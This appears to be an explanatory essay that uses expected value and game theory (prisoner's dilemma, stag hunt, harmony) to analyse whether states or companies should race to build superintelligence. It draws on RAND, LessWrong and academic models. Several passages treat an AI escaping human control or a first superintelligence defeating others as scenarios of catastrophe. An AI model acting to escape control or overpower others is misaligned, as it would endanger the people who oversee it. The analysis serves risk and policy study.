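# Expected value in AI race decisions: uncertain superintelligence, rival developers and present harms

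## Expected value and the games used to describe an AI race

An AI race is a competition among states or companies to build the most capable AI first. Much of the argument about it concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence could bring its first builder wealth and military power, it could escape human control, or it might never be built. Analysts mostly study the choice between racing and holding back using expected value, a way of comparing options with uncertain results, and game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

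The disputed claim is that racing is rational because a rival will build superintelligence anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good, so any arms control agreement would be "extremely unstable". The commentator Hunter Ash wrote in 2026, "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to." *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a LessWrong forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes both passages to rebut them.

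Proposals to halt development also meet the objection that a rival would gain an advantage. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, it cited a roadmap toward superintelligence from the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, with over 53 billion dollars of investment.

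The case for racing rests on premises that a person can doubt to different degrees. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is a critique of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can replace human thinking in most work). The premises it lists include that AGI is technically feasible soon and that some other actor is racing or probably will. How do doubt about superintelligence and the presence of a rival change the decision to race? And how should a decision-maker count the profits and harms of systems already in use, which exist whether or not superintelligence ever comes?

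### Expected value and the size of payoffs

The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker who thinks rain is 60 percent likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so the expected value of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella because 5 is higher.

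The better choice can change even if the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order. Suppose walking dry with free hands is now worth 8, carrying the umbrella 4 and getting wet 2, with the same chance of rain. Leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it is now better. In the first version, getting wet was 5 worse than carrying the umbrella and walking dry with free hands was 5 better, so the umbrella was worth carrying if the chance of rain was above one half. Here the differences are 2 and 4, so the chance of rain has to be above two thirds. A ranking of outcomes therefore isn't enough to decide a gamble, because the sizes of the differences matter too. Changing them here produced a reordering, meaning a change in which option has the higher expected value.

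The choice of unit and zero point does not affect the decision. Doubling every value in the first version and then adding 3 makes taking the umbrella worth 13 and leaving it worth 11, so taking it is still better. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, is called rescaling. It never changes which option has the higher expected value, because an expected value is a weighted average whose weights sum to one. Doubling every outcome therefore doubles every average, and adding 3 to every outcome adds 3 to every average. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a similar rescaling, which changes the temperature readings but not which of two cities is warmer.

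In modeling an AI race, an analyst can set the value of a world where nobody builds superintelligence at 0 and the gain from winning safely at 1 without assuming anything of substance. Those two choices fix the scale, so any further value is a substantive claim. Setting the loss from catastrophe at 9 means that catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good. Someone who sets it at 2 is using the same units but disagrees about how bad catastrophe is relative to a safe win.

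These values are utilities, which measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. Money measures this poorly. Daniel Bernoulli illustrated the problem in 1738 with a lottery ticket that has a 50% chance of paying 20,000 ducats. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it but a pauper cannot, because the same amount of money matters more to the pauper. Utilities don't have to be selfish. A government can give weight to foreign lives or to people not yet born, and expected value is calculated the same way.

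The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. It also lists four standing challenges to the theory: infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. A decision about superintelligence could plausibly involve all four.

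### Best replies and the four games

A rival developer's choices may depend heavily on what the other side does, whereas the weather does not depend on whether the walker has an umbrella. Game theory has terms for situations where players' choices affect each other. A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. A dominant strategy is a best reply to everything the other player might do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

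Roussel and colleagues illustrate equilibrium with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather have company than the better coffee. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. Neither friend has a dominant strategy, since each wants to go wherever the other goes, and the theory does not predict which shop they will pick.

In a two-player race, each side either builds as fast as it can ("races") or holds back ("pauses"). If the sides are alike, four payoffs describe the whole game, and game theorists label them with standard letters. R (reward) is what each side gets if both pause, and P (punishment) is what each gets if both race. If only one side races, it gets T (temptation) and the side that paused gets S (the sucker's payoff).

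In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S. Racing is better than pausing whether the rival pauses, because T exceeds R, or races, because P exceeds S. Racing is therefore the dominant choice for both sides, so both race and receive P, although both would have preferred R. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners to make the game clear to an audience of psychologists. The competition to build nuclear weapons can have the same structure. In the LessWrong post's version, building weapons costs 1, and a country that arms alone takes 2 from its opponent. Arming alone is then worth 1, both staying unarmed 0, both arming −1 and staying unarmed alone −2.

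In a stag hunt, R is the highest payoff and S the lowest, with T and P in between. Each side does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both sides prefer mutual pausing. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can leave to chase a hare. The game is also called a trust dilemma, assurance game or coordination game. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* applies the game to using nuclear weapons, as opposed to building them. A country that fires on a peaceful opponent suffers retaliation and gets −2, compared with 0 for restraint. If the opponent is going to fire, striking too gives −4 instead of −5 because it blunts the attack.

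Two other games, deadlock and harmony, are the extremes. In deadlock, racing is dominant (the best choice whatever the rival does) and both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual pausing, so they have nothing to negotiate. In harmony, pausing is dominant, so a treaty would only formalize what each side wants to do anyway.

Ash's argument depends on the difference between the two nuclear games. A country can build a bomb without using it, which makes deterrence possible. He holds that with AGI, building it and using it are the same action, and a side that has paused has nothing to retaliate with once its rival succeeds. On this view, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma because it resembles the construction of nuclear weapons and never reaches the stage at which restraint is stable. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the order of four payoffs, so one can test the claim by working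 them out.

### A basic model of the race

The LessWrong post supplies a model simple enough to do by hand. Two sides choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. If nobody builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it, that side wins safely with probability 1 − d and gains W, while the other loses L. With probability d the result is a catastrophe, and both sides lose D, no matter who built the system. If both race, each gets there first half the time. Let q be the probability that superintelligence arrives at all if someone races, and set q = 1 for now. The four payoffs follow:

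- Racing alone: T = (1 − d)W − dD
- Both pausing: R = 0
- Both racing: P = (1 − d)(W − L)/2 − dD
- Pausing alone: S = −(1 − d)L − dD

If W = L = 1, D = 9 and the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, racing alone is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. If both sides race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, leaving only the risk of catastrophe, which is worth −0.05 × 9 = −0.45. Pausing alone is worth −0.95 − 0.45 = −1.4, where the first term is the loss from the rival's safe win and the second is the risk of catastrophe. Each cell of the matrix gives the row player's payoff, then the rival's.

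| d = 0.05 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| Race | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

Racing gives a developer 0.5 instead of the 0 it would get by pausing if its rival pauses, and −0.45 instead of −1.4 if its rival races. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy, so both sides race and get −0.45 each, although they would each get 0 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and at these values Aschenbrenner and Ash are right about the incentives.

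Now raise the chance of catastrophe to 20 percent and leave everything else alone.

| d = 0.2 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| Race | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

Racing against a rival that pauses now gives −1, worse than the 0 from pausing too. Racing against a rival that races is still better than pausing, at −1.8 instead of −2.6. The game is now a stag hunt, and with these payoffs the switch to it happens at d = 0.1.

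The size of the catastrophe matters as much here as its probability. If d stays at 0.2 but D falls from 9 to 2, racing alone is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which restores the prisoner's dilemma. The order of the four payoffs determines which game the sides are playing, and each payoff is an expected value. Two governments that agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore be in different games because they disagree about how bad it would be.

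In both matrices, at 5 percent and at 20 percent, racing is the better choice if the rival is certain to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival's payoffs are enough to conclude that it will race. In the stag hunt, the rival wants to race only if it expects the other side to, so that conclusion requires evidence beyond its payoffs.

The model relies on several simplifications. The post sets W equal to L, so a rival's victory is as bad as one's own is good. Commenters pointed out that a rival may share many of one's values, which would make L smaller. With L = 0.2 and d = 0.01, mutual racing is worth about 0.31 to each side, more than the 0 from mutual pausing, and the game is a deadlock. The model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, because the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. The post's author replied to a commenter that without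 that assumption, harmony becomes possible when the risk is high, since racing against a racing rival adds a second chance of disaster. Finally, the model keeps d the same whether one side races or both, although competitors in a hurry may well skimp on safety.

A different set of assumptions leads to the same pair of games. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries choosing between a baseline and an accelerated pace. In its single-round model, AGI arrives whatever the countries do, so restraint makes it safer but does not prevent it, and acceleration by either country harms both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating against a cautious rival exceeds that harm, and a coordination game, the report's name for the stag hunt, when the gain is smaller than the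 harm.

Researchers still disagree about which game to start from. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman in 2024, and Young in 2025, called the race a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues set out to refute what they consider the prevailing view, that racing is the dominant strategy. A newer RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), starts from a single-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would yield the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

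We can't use the two matrices to decide between them, because their numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates. The values 1, 1 and 9 keep the arithmetic easy, and published estimates of d vary widely. Some people even doubt the assumption that catastrophe outweighs victory. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that, for an individual leader, superintelligence could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks that way may put W much closer to D.

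## Why doubt about superintelligence can leave the choice unchanged

The matrices for a 5 percent and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe both set q to 1, so that superintelligence was certain to arrive if anyone raced. Someone who puts q at one in ten might conclude that there is no need to race, or no need to pause. Neither conclusion follows if three premises hold:

1. The chance of superintelligence arriving is the same for every pair of choices in which someone builds. It is q whether one side races or both do.
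2. If superintelligence does not arrive, every choice pays the same. A failed race leaves both sides where a mutual pause would have left them.
3. Each side picks the option with the highest expected value.

Under these premises, doubt shrinks gains and losses in the same proportion, so whichever choice was better at q = 1 is still better.

### The proof

If at least one side races, superintelligence arrives with probability q (premise 1), and a given side gets a fixed amount c if it doesn't arrive (premise 2). When that side can expect V on arrival from a pair of choices, the pair's expected value is qV + (1 − q)c. Another such pair, worth V′ on arrival, has an expected value of qV′ + (1 − q)c. The difference is q(V − V′). As long as q is above zero, this has the same sign as V − V′, so q doesn't affect which pair has the higher expected value.

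Mutual pausing needs a separate check because nobody builds, so its payoff is c whatever the value of q. The difference between a pair worth V and mutual pausing is q(V − c), so q again changes only the size of the gap. With c set at 0, as in the basic model, q multiplies every payoff. Here is the matrix for d = 0.2 again, with q = 0.1.

| d = 0.2, q = 0.1 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
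| Pause | 0, 0 | −0.26, −0.1 |
| Race | −0.1, −0.26 | −0.18, −0.18 |

Every payoff is a tenth of what it was. Racing is still worse than pausing if the rival pauses (−0.1 against 0) and better if the rival races (−0.18 against −0.26), so the game is still a stag hunt. The game at d = 0.05 is also still a prisoner's dilemma, with the value of racing alone falling from 0.5 to 0.05.

This is easier to see with a story from *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), in which two tenants share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is flammable, a single candle will burn it down. A tenant whose neighbor lights candles anyway may as well enjoy some too, although neither would light one if the other didn't. Now suppose that all the candles come from one box, which is probably full of duds. A dud gives no light and starts no fire, so the chance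 of duds shouldn't affect whether a tenant lights a candle.

Tewolde (2021) proves a more general result in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*. Rescaling a player's payoffs, or adding a constant that depends only on what the rival does, leaves best replies and equilibria unchanged. No other transformation applied to each payoff separately preserves both in every game. The multiplier can differ between players, so if Washington puts q at 0.9 and Beijing puts it at 0.1, their disagreement doesn't affect the equilibria. Because constants can be added, premise 2 is stricter than it needs to be to keep best replies unchanged. For example, a rival's failed race might still leave it with better drones. If those drones harmed the other side equally whether that side had raced or paused, its best reply would stay the same.

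Roussel and colleagues find that more technological uncertainty makes pausing rational in more cases, which seems to contradict the rescaling argument. They describe their uncertainty variable, σ, as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, one of the two states always wins, and σ measures how much luck matters in deciding which. If the states are evenly matched, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent when σ is 0.1, but only to 68 percent when σ is 0.2. Because racing then gains less, a less severe catastrophe is enough to make pausing the better reply to a pause. If the loser gets nothing, the severity needed falls from 1.6 to 0.8 times the value of a safe win. The chance that nobody can build superintelligence is a different quantity. Under the first two premises, including it would multiply every payoff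 in their model by q and leave those thresholds unchanged.

Premise 3 is the least likely to describe real leaders accurately. Suppose a leader ignores any chance below 5 percent. At d = 0.2 and q = 1, she sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and pauses if her rival does. If q falls to 0.1 and d stays the same, she faces an 8 percent chance of a safe win and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. She ignores the 2 percent and races.

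Decision theorists would mostly call that a mistake. The standard defense of maximizing expected utility, given in *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives*, is a set of theorems by Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Jeffrey that derive it from plausible conditions on preferences. One common condition, independence, is close to the rescaling argument. If someone prefers one gamble to another, independence requires them to keep that preference when both gambles acquire the same chance of some third outcome, such as superintelligence never arriving. The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* reports that experiments from the mid-1960s onward also cast doubt on expected utility as an account of how people actually choose. Rescaling is therefore safer as advice to a government than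 as a prediction of what it will do.

### The threshold between the two games

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when racing stops being the best reply to a rival that pauses. Racing alone is worth q[(1 − d)W − dD] and pausing is worth 0. The two are equal when (1 − d)W = dD, which rearranges to

d = W/(W + D).

q has dropped out because it multiplied both terms. L never appeared, because a side cannot lose to a rival that isn't building. If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as a safe win is good, the threshold is 50 percent. It is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

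In this model, pausing is never a better reply to a racing rival than racing. Racing gains q(1 − d)(W + L)/2 more than pausing, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. D is missing from the expression because the model makes the danger the same whether one side builds or both do.

The 10 percent threshold applies to d, the chance of catastrophe once superintelligence exists. With q = 0.1 and d = 0.2, d is 20 percent, which is above the threshold. Someone who doubts superintelligence can easily make the mistake of comparing 10 percent with the overall chance of catastrophe, which is only 2 percent. The overall chance has to be compared with the threshold multiplied by q, which is 1 percent, so the risk is still above the threshold.

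*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the same threshold and uses it to dispute Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That claim holds only if D equals W. The post calls it conservative to set D at nine times W and plausible to set it at 99 times, since catastrophe would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. It notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero". It concludes that, by the lab leaders' own estimates, an agreement with China should be feasible. It describes checking compliance as the hard part.

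The executives' estimates don't establish this. If the ratio of D to W is nine, an estimate of 10 percent is exactly at the threshold, and "not zero" could be well below it. The result depends mostly on that ratio, and the post doesn't quote any of the executives on it. The author also concedes in a footnote that the race is a prisoner's dilemma for anyone whose estimate falls below the threshold, which is a weaker claim than the title makes.

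One commenter objected that the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of catastrophe, because the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe as it saw fit. If W is twice D, the threshold rises to 67 percent. The commenter doubted that leaders reason on that scale, and also raised the hope of escaping old age. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't consider life extension either, though the heads of AI labs very well might. If they do, a company's payoffs could put it in a different game from its own government.

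Two rivals can also set D differently. Suppose d is 0.2, W is 1, and one side sets D at 9 and the other at 2. The less worried side has a threshold of 33 percent, which is above d, so it races even if its rival pauses. The more worried side's best reply is then to race as well. Mutual pausing is stable only if d is above both thresholds. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds something similar in a model where players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival beyond some unknown level. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines whether a level of activity is an equilibrium. So a disagreement about how bad catastrophe would be can rule out a stable pause, even though the two sides can disagree about q without changing what either does.

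### If the second AI is dangerous too

If each side's AI, not only the winner's, can independently cause a catastrophe with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one does so when both sides race is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 percent. With W and L equal, the expected gain from winning and the expected loss from losing still cancel, so mutual racing is worth −0.36 × 9 = −3.24. Pausing against a racing rival is still worth −2.6, so pausing is now better whatever the rival does.

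This is the harmony game, in which it is wrong to argue that one side may as well race because the other will. With W = L = 1 and D = 9, the game is a stag hunt only when d is between 10 percent and one ninth, or about 11 percent, and a harmony game when d is higher. As before, q multiplies every payoff and so changes neither boundary, provided that superintelligence is possible either for both sides or for neither.

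Conitzer compares two assumptions about damage in a simpler model of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. A developer that starts the process gains 1 and causes expected damage r to both players. If the damage adds up when both start it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for r between 0.5 and 1. Above 1, refraining is best whatever the rival does. If a second process adds no damage, the game is a stag hunt for any r above 1. Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere in between. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the race stops once someone has built superintelligence. They leave the case of a loser who keeps building to future work.

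The claim that racing is the only sensible reply to a race therefore depends more on how much danger a second project adds than on q. A second project adds little danger if the first system would quickly shut down or take over all others, but it adds more if several systems could exist side by side, because each could cause a disaster.

### The Manhattan Trap

People also doubt how powerful superintelligence would be if it did arrive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the power that makes it worth racing for also makes the race dangerous. Advocates of racing assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well-informed actors that put their own survival first. From these assumptions, Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers.

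One danger of the race is war. A system that could neutralize nuclear deterrents would threaten every state that relies on them, so China or Russia would have reason to attack American data centers or chip plants before the system was complete. Secrecy is little help, because preventing rivals from stealing the research and keeping pace gives them more reason to attack.

Another danger is that a system able to overwhelm the world's militaries would be an existential threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. They would have little time to develop methods of control, because a decisive lead requires AI to improve too fast for rivals to match or stop it. The last danger is that whoever controlled the system would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy could survive that.

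Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would be powerful enough to overturn the military balance, and that otherwise it would change little. Dominance, subordination to a rival and loss of control all belong to the 10 percent case, so W, L and D shrink by the same proportion, as in the rescaling argument. Someone who dismisses extinction because they think no AI will ever be that powerful cannot consistently argue for racing to avoid permanent subordination to a Chinese AI.

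The danger of war doesn't shrink in the same way. A rival would attack because it feared the project would succeed, and the war would be just as destructive even if the project would have failed, so premise 2 is false. The argument also doesn't apply to people who want superintelligence mainly for economic growth, because they can expect a large prize from a system that could never defeat an army.

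Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In the basic model, this follows if states care only about survival. Winning then gives a state nothing it wouldn't get from mutual restraint, so W is 0 and the threshold W/(W + D) is 0 too. Any chance of catastrophe is enough to make the race a trust dilemma, so Katzke and Futerman don't need to estimate how likely loss of control is. But a state that wants dominance for its own sake has a positive W, and whether the race is a trust dilemma then depends on the estimate they don't give. They themselves quote Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the advantage the United States had after the Soviet collapse.

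Even a state that seeks only survival may race if it distrusts its rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Katzke and Futerman treat subordination to China as equal to extinction, so the United States builds. If there were only a 50 percent chance that superintelligence was possible, that would halve both risks, to 5 and 10 percent, and the United States would still build.

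The paper's payoff table doesn't match its text. If the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual, cooperating is better even against a rival that defects. Reversing the order gives the trust dilemma that the text describes.

They also hold that checks on a treaty could be "far from perfect" because racing is so dangerous. Their shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), adds that worse consequences would make states more tolerant of weak verification. Their own assumptions make this doubtful. With W = 0 and L = D, racing against a rival that pauses has an expected loss of dD, while pausing against one that races has an expected loss (1 − d)D/2 greater than racing would. Both amounts are proportional to D, so a worse catastrophe doesn't change how confident a state must be that its rival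 will pause before it should pause too. At d = 0.1 it must be at least 82 percent confident, and at d = 0.5 at least 33 percent. Weak verification is enough only if the dangers are likely as well as severe, so the case for it depends heavily on the risks of war and concentrated power.

The domestic danger also makes it unclear whose payoffs the game describes. Mutual restraint may be best for the citizens of both countries while racing alone is best for the governments that decide, because concentrated power harms most citizens but may benefit the officials who would hold it. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor, which hides this difference. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own model, noting that a party facing a presidential election every four years may favor policies against the country's long-term interest. The objection weakens the arguments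 from war and loss of control less, because extinction would kill leaders too.

### What smaller stakes do change

Rescaling preserves the ranking of choices inside the game, but it makes the game's payoffs smaller relative to everything outside it. At d = 0.2 and q = 1, each side is 1.8 better off if both pause than if both race. At q = 0.1, the difference is 0.18. Suppose a treaty requires inspections that expose military secrets, a loss of 0.3 to each side. The treaty is then better than a mutual race at q = 1 but worse at q = 0.1, and the two are equal when q is one in six.

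Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring strict enough to prove compliance can also threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman respond that a treaty on superintelligence would be valuable enough for states to accept a relatively high risk of exposure. This argument depends on the absolute size of the stakes, so doubt about superintelligence weakens it even though the game is still a trust dilemma.

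Smaller stakes weaken the case for racing too. At d = 0.05 and q = 1, racing gains a side 0.5 if its rival pauses and 0.95 if its rival races. At q = 0.1, the gains are 0.05 and 0.095. Suppose a government could instead spend the race money on hospitals worth 0.1 to it. It should race at q = 1 and build the hospitals at q = 0.1, whatever its rival does.

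## When doubt about superintelligence changes the choice

Doubt about whether superintelligence will arrive doesn't change the choice in the basic model, because the model assumes that a failed race has the same payoff as a pause and that a second racer makes superintelligence no more likely. Neither assumption is obviously true. A country that races for ten years and fails has spent a lot of money and may have gained useful software. Two projects may succeed where one would have failed. Doubt about other things, such as how much the winner would gain, can also change the choice, because it doesn't shrink every payoff by the same proportion.

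### Payoffs before AGI arrives

In RAND's single-round model, Abraham and colleagues give the first country to build AGI a payoff of A. The other gets a smaller payoff, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both payoffs by c.

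Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is more than c and a coordination game, or stag hunt, if it is less.

The RAND report assigns no numbers to these letters. With the illustrative values A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1, a country that accelerates alone gains 0.25 × 8 = 2 and loses 1. Two cautious countries can expect 6 each, and two accelerating countries can expect 5 each. If only one accelerates, it can expect 7 and its rival can expect 3, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

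RAND's repeated model spreads the race over many rounds, each with probability p of ending without AGI. If AGI doesn't arrive, the countries collect an interim return on their progress and play another round. The return is C for each if both are cautious and D for each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the cautious country gets E. When AGI arrives, the game ends with the single-round payoffs.

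In the simpler variant, each country chooses a pace at the start and keeps it. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p)((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

A country that accelerates alone has a net gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c once AGI arrives, which is 1 with these numbers. It loses C − F in every round without AGI. If that loss is 0.5, the condition becomes (1 − p)/p < 0.5, so restraint holds only if p is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds, the countries can expect two rounds without AGI, and a country that accelerates loses 1 in total, which cancels its gain. At p = 0.5, they can expect one such round, so the loss is only 0.5 and accelerating is worthwhile. At p = 0.9, they can expect nine, so a country that accelerates loses 4.5 for a gain of 1.

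In this example, doubt that AGI is close makes restraint stable only because C is greater than F. If the two were equal, C − F would be zero and the condition would fail at every value of p. Both paces would then have the same interim returns, and doubt would not change the choice, as in the rescaling argument.

If F is above C, doubt favors racing. Suppose that c is 3, so accelerating alone loses 1 when AGI arrives, and that it earns an extra 0.5 in every round without AGI. Restraint now holds only if p is *below* two thirds. A country holds back because of the danger if it expects AGI soon, but accelerates to collect the interim returns if it expects AGI late.

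The RAND report lists a high p and a C greater than F among the conditions that make cooperation easier to sustain. The first condition depends on the second. RAND does not estimate either return, and which is larger depends on how much current systems earn and how much damage they do.

In RAND's other variant, a country can also respond to what its rival did earlier. Both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate for good. Suppose c is again 1 and all the interim returns are equal. A country that breaks the truce can expect 7 if AGI arrives in that round, but only 5 if it arrives later, because its rival will then be accelerating too. Its expected payoff is 7(1 − p) + 5p, or 7 − 2p, compared with 6 for keeping the truce. Restraint therefore holds if p is above one half, even though the interim returns favor neither pace. Doubt that AGI is close can change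 the choice here because a head start is worth less when the rival has time to respond.

RAND finds that this kind of truce is stable if p is close enough to 1 and C is above D. This holds even if F is above C, because a country that accelerates alone earns F for only one round before its rival accelerates too. The threat works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated, so RAND's case for cooperation depends on verification.

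Both variants represent doubt about AGI as a longer expected wait for it. Since p is fixed and below 1, AGI is certain to arrive eventually, and raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the average wait from two rounds to ten. RAND leaves to future work the possibility that AGI never arrives. That possibility can't simply be added to the formulas, because they give returns in every round equal weight. If AGI never arrived, the interim returns would add up without limit, so even a tiny chance of that outcome would determine the choice.

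### Projects that fail separately

In the basic model, either anyone who races can achieve superintelligence or nobody can. The following calculation, which does not come from a published paper, extends that model by assuming instead that each project succeeds with probability s, independently of the other.

Take a side whose rival is racing, with W = L = 1, D = 9 and d = 0.2. Joining the race changes the outcome in two cases:

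- **Only its own project succeeds.** This has probability s(1 − s). There would otherwise have been no superintelligence, so the change is worth −1, the value of racing alone.
- **Both projects succeed.** This has probability s². The rival would have built superintelligence anyway, and half the time the side now gets there first. Unless there is a catastrophe, that turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1, so the change is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8.

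Joining a race is better than pausing if 0.8s² > s(1 − s), which simplifies to s > 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Below that, pausing is the best reply to a race. It is also the best reply to a pause, because racing alone is worth −s. Pausing is therefore best whatever the rival does, which turns the stag hunt into a harmony game. Here is the matrix when each project has a 10 percent chance.

| d = 0.2, s = 0.1 | Rival pauses | Rival races |
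| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 0, 0 | −0.26, −0.1 |
| Race | −0.1, −0.26 | −0.34, −0.34 |

When the two projects' failures are independent, only the mutual racing cell differs from the case where both sides share a single 10 percent chance that superintelligence is possible. Its value falls from −0.18 to −0.34 because a second project raises the chance of superintelligence from 10 to 19 percent and nearly doubles the risk of catastrophe. Under shared doubt, a second project leaves the chance of superintelligence at 10 percent.

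When the danger is low, racing is better than restraint even if the projects fail independently. At d = 0.05, racing alone is worth 0.5 if it succeeds, so joining the race is an improvement in both cases and racing is best at every value of s. Joining requires a higher chance of success when the danger is higher. At d = 0.5, each project's chance has to be above 0.89.

Most people who doubt superintelligence probably have a mixture of reasons. They may suspect both that nobody can build it and that any particular project will be mismanaged. The calculation still works for a mixture if we replace s with the probability that, if our project succeeds, the rival's would have succeeded without us.

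Suppose two officials both give each project a 10 percent chance of building superintelligence. One thinks superintelligence is 12.5 percent likely to be possible and that, if it is, each project has an 80 percent chance of building it. The other thinks it is 50 percent likely to be possible but gives each project only a 20 percent chance in that case. If the rival is racing, the first official should race, because 80 percent is above the 56 percent threshold, and the second should pause. Asking them only how likely a project is to succeed would not reveal this disagreement.

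Developers who rely on the same method will tend to succeed or fail together. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) point out that progress may come from more computing power or from different approaches to algorithms, which leaves some room for one developer to fail while another succeeds. A rival that fails this decade may succeed in the next, so s is higher over thirty years than over ten. The case for pausing while a rival races is therefore strongest for someone who thinks the rival's project is likely to fail for good.

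### Racing that makes superintelligence more likely

A second racer can raise the chance of superintelligence even if the two projects don't fail independently, because it adds money, talent and computing power to the field. At d = 0.2, if superintelligence arrives, pausing while a rival races is worth −2.6 and racing is worth −1.8. Racing therefore loses its advantage if joining multiplies the chance of arrival by more than 2.6/1.8, or about 1.44.

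Suppose a rival racing alone has a 50 percent chance of building superintelligence. Pausing is then worth −1.3. If a second racer raises the chance to 70 percent, racing is worth −1.26 and is slightly better. If the second racer raises it to 80 percent, racing is worth −1.44 and pausing is better. Halving all these chances would halve the payoffs without changing which option is better in either case. The decision therefore depends on how much a second racer raises the chance in proportion to its original level.

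In RAND's model, accelerating makes a country more likely to be first but doesn't bring AGI closer, because p, the probability of AGI in each round, is the same at either pace. This is an odd assumption for a model of speed, and it probably makes acceleration look safer than it is. The report does suggest letting p change from round to round as knowledge accumulates.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does let speed affect when AGI arrives. Firms in its model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of AGI earlier. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both their total speed and the chance that AGI, once built, leads to disaster, so an extra competitor can matter even if it brings no new resources.

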